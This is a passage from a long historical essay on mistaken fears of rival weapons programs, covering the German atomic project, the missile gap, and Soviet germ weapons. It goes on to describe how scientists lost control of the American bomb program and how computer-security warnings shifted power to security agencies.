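They were right that Germany was researching uranium. When war began that September, before Roosevelt's uranium committee existed, the German army's ordnance office started a uranium project and took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics as its main site. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that Paul Harteck, one of the chemists who had written to the War Office that spring, oversaw work on enriching uranium and producing heavy water.

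Germany gave up the idea of an atomic bomb in 1942, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was looking for new weapons after the invasion of the Soviet Union, but when he met the physicists in June, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, expressed skepticism. Belfield attributes the decision to Hitler and gives several reasons. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed its scarce raw materials and workers for other weapons, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

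Historians disagree about whether the wartime project Germany gave up was a nuclear weapons program. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that it was and that the scientists knew what they were doing. Others reply that the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function, and that the project only studied the possible uses of fission. On either account, Germany never built the huge plants that a bomb required.

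Roosevelt ordered fast research in October 1941, and the heavy spending came after June 1942, so the American program grew just as the German threat that had justified it was disappearing. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when American investigators following the armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the program at about this time, but the American plants were largely built by then.

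Better intelligence in 1942 might have changed the decision. Without it, the American scientists were "surely right" to promote and lead the program that year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). A reader of that article suggested that the Allies had better answers to a German bomb, such as winning the war first or sabotaging the German project. The Allies did attack heavy-water production in Norway. Sabotage lowers $q$ without making the weapon arrive sooner. But destroying heavy water would not have stopped a German project that had found a way to separate uranium-235, and the Allies did not know how far Harteck had got with the separation.

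### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither Report, which a panel of experts wrote for President Eisenhower, warned in November of a missile gap. With enough ICBMs, the Soviet Union could destroy most American bombers on the ground and escape retaliation. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union had an ICBM, but they didn't know whether it would soon have hundreds.

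The largest early figures came from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in operation in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. A footnote explained that the analysts had chosen both numbers arbitrarily, to give some idea of Soviet industrial capacity. They had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missiles.

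In February 1960 the intelligence agencies forecast how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. A CIA history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, edited by Bird and Bird, compares their forecasts with the numbers analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
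| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The armed services had an interest in the answer, because Soviet strength affected their share of the defense budget. In August 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, forecast 700 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA forecast 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Self-interest may explain why the Air Force's figure was the highest, but even the lowest was more than twice the real number.

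Because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, all the agencies wrongly assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. The rocket flew well, but it was enormous, its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and it needed massive launch facilities. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model.

There were signs before 1961 that the Soviet Union was not building missiles on the scale Americans feared. By August 1959 American analysts had counted 25 Soviet test flights, fewer than the 30 to 40 an expert panel had expected, and the panel concluded that the program was proceeding at a deliberate pace. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. One analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen a workforce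 close to that size.

The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was hard to refute because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months, and they ended altogether after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Bird and Bird describe refuting the claim as proving a negative. Each empty photograph lowered the chance of a large hidden force only a little, like the poor search in the invented example.

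Satellites improved the search. The first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Even then, the estimates of Soviet missile strength came down in stages. In its estimate of 7 June 1961, the CIA (1961) still could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the test range, but thought there was reasonably good evidence for at least two to four. It put the number of launchers in mid-1961 at 50 to 100.

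The big revision came on 21 September, in an estimate that appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Most agencies now thought the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force, although a country that was bluffing would have behaved the same way.

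Belfield, relying on Ellsberg's memoir, dates the discovery that there were exactly four Soviet ICBMs to the June 1961 estimate, which is too early. In September analysts still thought the base at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, might have as few as two launchers, or four or more, and they firmly identified it as an ICBM site only in 1962. By October 1963, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), they had concluded that the first Soviet ICBM had only ever had four launchers at one complex. American officials were therefore less certain in 1961 than Ellsberg's story suggests. The Soviets still weren't ahead, since the United States had about forty operational ICBMs that year, more than the top of the September range.

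The new estimates also led Ellsberg to begin doubting his assumption that the Soviet Union, like Hitler, wanted to conquer the world. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had passed up the only period in which a crash program might have let him destroy the American bombers. In terms of the inequality, learning that the Soviet Union had built few missiles lowered Ellsberg's estimate of $H$ as well as of $q$.

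The fear of a gap enlarged an American missile program that already existed. The United States had tried and failed to launch an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success. After Sputnik it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Belfield says it did not slow its ICBM program between 1960 and 1962, as the gap vanished, but Bird and Bird say the new estimates did help officials plan weapons purchases more rationally in 1962 and 1963.

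A similar scare over bombers came first. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. Belfield says the Soviet Union made only 93 M-4 bombers, which could not reach the continental United States. He leaves out the Bear, the other main Soviet heavy bomber. American intelligence counted 85 to 100 Bears in 1963, and analysts at the time thought Soviet heavy bombers could reach the United States and return if they refueled on the way. Even so, the danger was much smaller than forecast.

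### Germ weapons between the wars and after 1972

Suspicions about germ weapons are harder to settle than those about the missile gap were. Missiles could be photographed, but a laboratory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

In July 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed claimed in an article that German agents had released harmless bacteria near Paris Metro stations to learn how air currents would carry germs underground. The story helped interest British officials in germ warfare. In 1936 Maurice Hankey, secretary of the government's main defense committee, took charge of a new committee on the subject, which at first worked mostly on protecting the public. France, which had studied germ weapons in the 1920s, resumed its research in the mid-1930s. In Canada, Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, urged his government in 1937 to prepare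 for germ warfare and later helped start Canadian research.

In 1942 Britain went beyond defense and tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island. Germany did only limited research, and Hitler forbade work on offensive germ weapons that same year. It was reasonable to suspect the Germans, who had infected enemy livestock during the First World War, but the British and Canadians greatly overestimated their program. Steed's article was at most one of several causes of the British program. Officials who read it already feared German rearmament, and his claims about the Metro did not show that Germany could make a weapon.

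President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ-weapons program in history. Belfield attributes the program at least partly to a mistake, because Soviet leaders thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat on the treaty.

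Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its biological weapons program gave suspicious Soviet officials little reason to change their minds, since a government planning to cheat would have said the same thing. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections that might have confirmed his claim. Some Soviet insiders seem to have sincerely believed that the American program continued in secret. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the main Soviet germ-weapons organization, recalled that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991.

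Belfield also describes a large group of Soviet officials, officers and factory managers who gained from the program and lobbied for it. They had reason to tell their superiors that the Americans were cheating, whether or not they believed it. Even a justified suspicion would have been a weak reason to build, because the Soviet Union could already answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so $H$ was far lower than it had been for the refugees of 1939. Disbelief in Nixon's promise can explain why the Soviet Union kept some research going, but not the size of the program.

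### Rivals who were really building

The Soviet Union built its atomic bomb in response to the American one. Before 1941, Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. The spy reports that revived their research described real British and American work, so this was a rare case in which a government's fear of a secret foreign program was correct.

The United States made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, expecting its bomb to take a decade. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Underestimating a rival can also be dangerous, because a government that expects a long monopoly has less reason to prepare for its end or to bargain while it is ahead.

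According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American program. The Americans had started that program largely out of fear of Germany, which was not building a bomb, and it helped a much more capable rival build one sooner. A full account of $C$ would have to include this, though in 1942 few people in Washington were weighing the danger of a Soviet bomb against that of a German one.

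### How often the fear is mistaken

Belfield meant his two cases as a warning against assuming a race, and they cannot show how common such mistakes are. He relied mainly on two books and did not select the cases from a defined larger set. To measure the frequency, a historian would have to list every time a government suspected a rival program, including the times it decided not to respond. Belfield suggests that intelligence may have been accurate in the naval race before the First World War. One of his readers thinks that American assessments of Soviet thermonuclear weapons, the far more powerful successors of the first atomic bombs, may have been accurate or too low.

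He does have some theoretical reasons to expect overestimates. Frightened officials would rather overestimate a threat than underestimate it, and armed forces and weapons makers get larger budgets if the enemy looks strong. The Air Force's forecasts fit this well, but the estimate of the Soviet atomic bomb doesn't, so these incentives don't always lead to overestimates.

One of Belfield's readers also accused him of judging with hindsight. Belfield had already defended the physicists' choice as reasonable given what they knew, and he replied that joining the missile effort around 1957 to 1959 was defensible too. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a buildup *suboptimal* when it is poorly matched to the state's security environment. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, some mistaken programs were not suboptimal in this sense.

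That defense justifies starting a program better than it justifies continuing one. One reader of Belfield's essay argued that people who have invested heavily in a program are much less likely to abandon it when the evidence changes. Another thought the tragedy of the American bomb program was that it continued after Germany had dropped out. Belfield agrees that stopping is probably harder than not starting.

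### The security dilemma and secrecy

A government that acts on a false fear can also make it come true. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*. One state takes steps to protect itself, another sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither wants to attack, because each can see the other's weapons more easily than its intentions.

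Using the earlier numbers, suppose that states A and B each build when they see more than a 20 percent chance that the other is building. At first neither has a program. A puts the chance at 25 percent and starts one. B thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that A is building until it discovers A's program, and then it starts its own. When A's spies report this, A's leaders conclude that they were right all along. If A had put the chance at 15 percent, neither state would have built anything.

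Belfield thinks a dilemma of this kind continued after the missile gap had closed. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let the Soviet Union know the United States had seen through its bluff. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and may have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield describes two Soviet nuclear tests, including the largest explosion in history on 30 October, as the immediate response. But the speech is a poor explanation for the tests, because American analysts had already mentioned a current Soviet test series in their September estimate, and a bomb of that size takes more than nine days to design and build. The speech may still have made Khrushchev more suspicious of President Kennedy.

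Secrecy prevents governments from correcting their mistakes. Soviet secrecy hid the weakness of the missile force, and Khrushchev exploited this by boasting in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. In June, CIA analysts accepted the claim. Khrushchev may have hoped to gain influence without spending much, but he also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

American secrecy made the error harder to correct. Belfield says that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts and classified the 1961 correction above top secret. Two years later, the cover note on a new estimate still forbade readers to copy it or reveal that it existed. Ellsberg came to think that his security clearances had been his "undoing", because access to secret estimates gave him and his colleagues confidence in a threat that did not exist. Some of the secrecy had a good purpose, since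 the United States could have lost Penkovsky and the satellites as sources by publishing what they had revealed. But it also kept most of the people arguing about the gap from seeing the best evidence against it.

Software may be harder to check than missiles. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be impossible. Belfield suggests watching for things a large AI program would need, such as computing power and government money, and checking whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. Flerov supposedly noticed a similar lack of papers in 1942, and this sign would be just as ambiguous for AI.

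## What happened when nuclear scientists asked the state to build

The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1939 had neither money nor authority, so they went to the American government. Over the next three years, it spent far more than they had asked for and took over most of the decisions.

### A request for a go-between

In his letter of 2 August 1939, Einstein asked Roosevelt to support research on chain reactions, not to build a bomb. He was almost certain that a chain reaction would soon be possible, but "much less certain" that it would lead to extremely powerful bombs. He suggested that the president choose someone he trusted to stay in touch with the physicists, perhaps unofficially. This person would keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments by finding private donors and perhaps industrial laboratories with the right equipment.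 Under this plan the physicists would have stayed at their universities and gone on choosing their own experiments.

Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October. By Sachs's account, the president said the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". On his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein takes the remark to show that Roosevelt was at first interested in deterring a German bomb rather than in having a new weapon to use.

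Roosevelt appointed three officials instead of one go-between: Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the army and the navy. Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended the first meeting, on 21 October, as guests. Szilard recalled that the army's Colonel Adamson lectured them that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely replied that Congress could then perhaps cut the army's budget, and Adamson snapped that the scientists would get their money.

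The physicists got very little. A few days later, Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, proposed a pile of about 100 metric tons of graphite containing 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide, though he admitted that nobody could predict whether it would work. The committee recommended 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, for measurements only. By November 1940, the physicists had spent about $3,200 of the first $6,000, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

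Because the government paid for so little, it had little control over the physicists. They still decided what to measure and which results to leave unpublished, but they could not make officials move faster. In June 1940 Briggs asked a group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner what the work needed, and they estimated the cost at about $140,000. The first contract, for $40,000, went to Columbia that November, fifteen months after Einstein signed his letter.

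By then the people who had first raised the alarm had lost their informal place on the committee. In June Roosevelt had created the National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush and put the uranium committee inside it. The new uranium committee had seven members, including Pegram, Urey and Breit, but not Szilard, Fermi, Wigner or Teller. Those four had belonged to the small group of foreign-born physicists whom Smyth largely credits with the early attempts to win government support. Breit often consulted Wigner and Teller, so the committee still heard some of their views. Fermi and Szilard returned in the summer of 1941 as members of technical subcommittees, where they could advise on reactors and theory but not on whether to build a weapon.

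### The British report and Bush's takeover

The British went further than the Americans because a committee of established scientists became convinced that a bomb would work. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". In its July 1941 report, the committee estimated that a bomb would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT and that a plant able to supply three a month would cost about £5 million. It recommended giving the work the highest priority.

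The committee also gave a new reason for building a bomb. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a British bomb mainly as an answer to a German one. The committee mentioned German interest in heavy water, but argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon unless all of them disarmed. A government that accepted this reasoning could justify building a bomb without a particular rival, and would have no reason to stop when Germany lost. Churchill approved the project that August, writing that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement.

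Although Briggs did not pass on the British report, Bush received a draft through his own committee's London office. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to its detailed production plans and to the scientists who wrote them, whom Bush, his colleague James Conant and Roosevelt all respected. Szilard had been asking for support for two years, but he had no senior post and no plan for a bomb. Smyth adds that Bush had reports from the American academy and news from Urey and Pegram's visit to England, and that a number of physicists were urging action.

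Some of the scientists' appeals relied on fear of a rival. In 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the academy's review, advised that "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission first (Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*). But the program was still small that autumn. By November the government had approved sixteen uranium projects costing a total of about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

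On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt gave him permission to move quickly on research but not to start production. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* adds that Bush was also to find out what a bomb would cost. According to Reed, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless treat this meeting as the basic decision to proceed.

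They also agreed that only six people would discuss general policy: Roosevelt, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. The physicists therefore lost any formal say in the bomb's purpose just as the president agreed to fund it properly. Bush and Conant could pass on scientists' opinions but were not obliged to, and neither had been among the people who gave the original warnings.

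### Under the army

In March 1942 Bush wrote to Roosevelt that the United States might already be in a race with its enemies (*Bush-FDR Letter*, 1942). That June he and Conant sent the president a plan for full-scale production, which Roosevelt approved by initialing the cover letter. Wellerstein considers this the decision that made the American program unique, since several countries had research programs but only the United States produced bombs during the war. The plan covered the plants in detail and predicted a bomb by early 1944. According to Wellerstein, Bush and Conant did not say whether the purpose was to deter an enemy or to attack one.

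General Leslie Groves took command in September, overseen by a committee with one member each from the army, the navy and Bush's research office. Bush hoped this would give scientists better access to decisions, according to the Department of Energy. His report put the cost of the plants at $500 million, though the government eventually spent more than $2 billion. Roosevelt approved the plants on 28 December. His approval was almost inevitable by then, because he had already committed himself in stages. *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, by the Department of Energy, concludes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project." A scientist who wanted to attach conditions to the program, such as a promise to stop if Germany did, would have had trouble finding the moment to ask.

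By this time Szilard was arguing over supplies at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Compton was in charge and Fermi was building the first reactor. In September 1942, Szilard (1942) complained in *Metal Production* that the existing equipment could handle only 125 pounds of uranium metal a day. He wrote that the laboratory was not to blame, because until recently it had "lacked the necessary authority". He later said that money had been too short until December 1941, and that afterwards there was enough, but the Chicago scientists could not make their own arrangements with industry. Compton found Szilard so disruptive that he asked him to leave Chicago within 48 hours. Szilard stayed with the project, but army security agents watched him.

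In 1943, *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* asked the general to thank the scientists and acknowledged that their work "must be circumscribed by very special restrictions". They kept a great deal of control over technical matters, and the reactor worked largely as Fermi and Szilard had planned. But the scientists no longer controlled the program's size, secrecy or purpose.

### Two Soviet appeals

In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov in Soviet Ukraine, asked the defense commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, for a uranium laboratory. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, wrote that uranium-235 could very likely serve as an explosive and could power airplanes, ships and tanks almost without limit. Physicists lacked a way to separate it, but he said that he and two colleagues had found one, using a centrifuge with several chambers. A commission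 of the Academy of Sciences had approved the method, and the three had since devised a better one. He wanted engineers, chemists and military specialists to work alongside them.

Maslov failed to persuade Timoshenko, although his technical case was in some ways more specific than Einstein's. He did not mention a rival, beyond noting that most of the research came from abroad. Leading Moscow scientists also strongly criticized the idea of a military program, and the Soviet Union was not yet at war. Any of these could explain why Timoshenko did nothing. The American committee had been nearly as cautious with Szilard, even though it had Einstein's letter. Britain and the United States acted only when their senior scientists agreed that a bomb was practical.

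Kurchatov was scientific director of the small program that the Soviet government started in late 1942 and early 1943 to develop nuclear weapons, but he still had to appeal for more support. On 29 September 1944, he told Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, that a "colossal development of this work" was taking place abroad (Kurchatov 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). He called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory" and asked for an effort worthy of a great state.

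Kurchatov's claim was true, and Beria could check it against the spies' reports. But Stalin did not give the bomb priority for money and labor until August 1945, after Hiroshima. Kurchatov had the government's trust and had appealed to both fear of rivals and national prestige, but he could not decide how large his program would be. The Soviet Union was exhausted and fighting for survival in 1944, so Beria may have believed him and still thought that tanks mattered more.

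### When the German reason disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, with the British team in early 1944. He had set himself a strict condition for taking part. In a 1985 article excerpted in Miller (2005), he explains that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. He never imagined using it first, even against the Germans.

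Rotblat doubted almost from the start that his reason for being there really held, but he could not rule out a German shortcut, he says in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. In March he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat told the same story to an interviewer for The New York Review of Books. Both accounts rely on his memory of a private conversation at least four decades earlier. Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to listen to the BBC, also told him he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

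When Rotblat learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave. According to *Rotblat Account*, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented some of the conversations in it. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. His official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

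Pablo, a reader of Belfield's essay, points out that Rotblat's colleagues had the same information he acted on when he left the project. Rotblat says the reason they most often gave him for staying was that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He could not easily have surveyed them, because he was not allowed to discuss the subject once he had decided to leave.

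People had joined on the condition that a rival was building a bomb. When that condition lapsed, the program continued because it now had a budget, careers that depended on it, and other purposes. Some of those purposes were older than the news about Germany. In June 1943, Roosevelt and Bush had talked about possibly using the bomb against Japan. In September 1944, at Hyde Park in New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it on the Japanese "after mature consideration". The following April, Groves (1945) stated the program's purpose to Stimson without mentioning Germany. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he wrote that the bomb should end the war sooner and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead.

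Even Szilard, the most anxious of the warners, did not always make his support depend on a German bomb. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up the work. According to the Department of Energy's account of his letter, he thought that people would not understand atomic weapons, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used them in the current war. He could reasonably change his mind, and a year and a half later he was trying to prevent their use against Japan.

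A government can continue a program after the original reason for it is gone without committing the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose it starts a $2 billion program because it values protection from a rival at $3 billion, and the rival gives up after the government has spent $1.5 billion. Another use for the weapon, worth $600 million, would not have justified starting the program, but it does justify spending the remaining $500 million.

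Rotblat dreaded a world with atomic bombs, and in late 1944 almost all of the harm he feared still lay ahead. Stopping the project could not recover the money already spent, but it might have avoided or postponed some of that harm. Groves and Rotblat could therefore agree on every fact about Germany and still reach opposite conclusions. The United States was also still at war with Japan, so someone who had joined after Pearl Harbor to help win that war still had the same reason to stay.

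### Advice about using the bomb

Those who stayed could at least hope to influence how the government used the weapon. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to Stimson. Szilard was a member, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text. The committee argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would damage other countries' trust in the United States and set off an arms race. It suggested demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place.

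Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, formed the scientific panel of a committee that Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb. That same month they reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Fermi had been in the group that first approached the government. The Chicago scientists failed partly because these four, who had more access, disagreed with them.

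Szilard then tried a petition. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. He rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and that the country might in some circumstances have to launch them. It asked only that the country first publish its surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept. These concessions raised the number of signatures to 70, including his own and Wigner's.

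One day after the first test, the signers wrote to the president that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". That fear had been their original reason for building the bomb. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Two later lists in the same government file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and many entries give the date when the person's job ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that someone used the lists to retaliate.

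Even if Truman had read it, he would also have had contrary advice from Stimson's committee and its scientific panel. The British government had a stronger formal position than the scientists. Under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943, the United States could not use the bomb on anyone without British consent. It requested and received that consent in the summer of 1945.

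### International control and civilian oversight

Defenders of the scientists who joined can reply that these scientists had more influence on what happened after the war. Szilard, Wigner and Teller had hoped from the beginning that atomic weapons would force nations to accept a common authority over their armed forces. Bush and Roosevelt had briefly discussed postwar control in October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war.

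In 1944 Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill and urged them to tell the world about the bomb, so that countries could agree on its control before an arms race began. At Hyde Park that September, the two leaders rejected the proposal in writing. Wellerstein thinks Roosevelt came away from his meeting with Bohr mainly afraid that Bohr might tell the Soviets or others about the project.

Bush did better. He lobbied Stimson during the war for a system under which the United States would give up its bombs, and in September 1945 he warned Truman in a letter that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". Bush also argued in the letter, which Wellerstein quotes in his interview with Grace, that sharing scientific knowledge would give little away because the real secrets lay in manufacturing and in the details of the bomb. In spring 1946 Oppenheimer was the leading scientist among the consultants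 who drew up a plan for an international agency to own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union would not accept it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

The scientists persuaded their own government to propose international control, even though they had been forbidden to discuss policy. They had no way to make Stalin agree. An offer in 1944 might have had a better chance, as Bohr believed, but by then Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb and Kurchatov was working on one.

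The scientists had more success at home. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large part in running atomic energy. Szilard and younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to fight it. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a commission of five civilians in charge. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who had the most access to officials, had supported the army's bill. The scientists who won had lobbied from outside the government, after Hiroshima ended the secrecy. Congress listened to them because they had built the bomb, so joining the bomb project did bring them some influence, but only once the weapon existed.

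Although civilians controlled the new commission, its main business was making nuclear weapons. The act also barred it from sharing information with Britain, whose scientists had persuaded Bush to go ahead in 1941. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Atomic Energy Act gave the commission a General Advisory Committee of scientists. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Fermi, Rabi and Conant were members. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash program for a hydrogen bomb, a weapon that gets much of its energy by fusing light nuclei and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

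All eight committee members present advised against building the weapon. Six hoped that the United States could set an example by not building it. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other nations to promise not to develop it. The committee also thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so along with their warning, the members gave the weapon's supporters reason to think it could be built.

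On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Teller and Lawrence had campaigned for it, and military leaders wanted it too. This time the rival was real, because Soviet scientists were already studying such a weapon. The committee had argued that American atomic bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. It had also recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. Truman's administration did expand production, but it rejected the advice that would have limited the arsenal.

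The defeat of the 1949 advisers is much better evidence than the failure of the 1945 petitioners that joining a government does not give scientists control over what it builds. The petitioners had no official standing and never reached the president, whereas the advisers had an official role and expert knowledge, and almost all agreed.

Belfield thinks the scientists still gave up their power too easily. He points out that Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and the physicist Hans Bethe all opposed the hydrogen bomb but kept working for the program. Ellsberg could name only one person who quit over the bomb, his own father, who designed factories and kept his reason to himself. Belfield suggests that leaving, or threatening to leave, can change what a government does. Rotblat's departure is a poor test of this, since he left alone and could not tell others why.

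If a group of scientists had threatened to leave in 1940 or 1941, the government would have found them very hard to replace, but that was when they were most afraid of Germany and least willing to stop. By the end of 1944 they had much less reason to continue, and the government already had most of what it needed from them.

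## How declared threats gave power to security agencies: computer networks and biodefense

The nuclear scientists asked the state for help, and the army ended up running their project. In computer security, some of the people who confirmed the danger already had ties to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The NSA prepared an early draft of the first presidential directive on computer security, which gave the agency a leading role.

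### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat calling something a security problem as an act, much like making a promise, because it changes what people are allowed to do. The speaker usually claims that the survival of a state or a nation is at stake, and an audience that accepts the claim tolerates measures that break the normal rules, such as emergency spending without the usual debate. The theorists generally prefer that an issue return to ordinary politics, a process they call *desecuritization*.

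According to the theory, a warning can securitize an issue whether or not it is accurate. In 1998 the theory's founders thought that warnings about hackers had failed to do so. They wrote that the Pentagon had tried, but that the issue had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum disagreed in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). As evidence that the warnings had succeeded, they listed a presidential commission of 1996, the prominence of computer networks in the new Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy of 2003 and a NATO-backed center in Estonia. These examples show that the warnings produced new organizations. They are weaker evidence of securitization in the strict sense, which requires breaking normal rules, because a president can appoint a commission without breaking any.

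Hansen and Nissenbaum also describe three ways people usually talk about threats to networks. People imagine disasters in which banks, power and transport all fail at once, although nothing of the kind has happened. They appeal to everyday experience, since someone who has had a credit card number stolen can more easily imagine thieves looting a whole bank. They also present the problem as technical, which makes experts' choices look politically neutral.

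### From *WarGames* to a presidential directive

The warning that reached President Reagan in 1983 dated from April 1967, when Willis Ware, who headed computer science at RAND, told a conference that someone who broke into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest. The Defense Department was about to build such a network, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the network's chief scientist begged his supervisor not to burden the team with security, and the team went ahead without it. He said a security requirement would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first airplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

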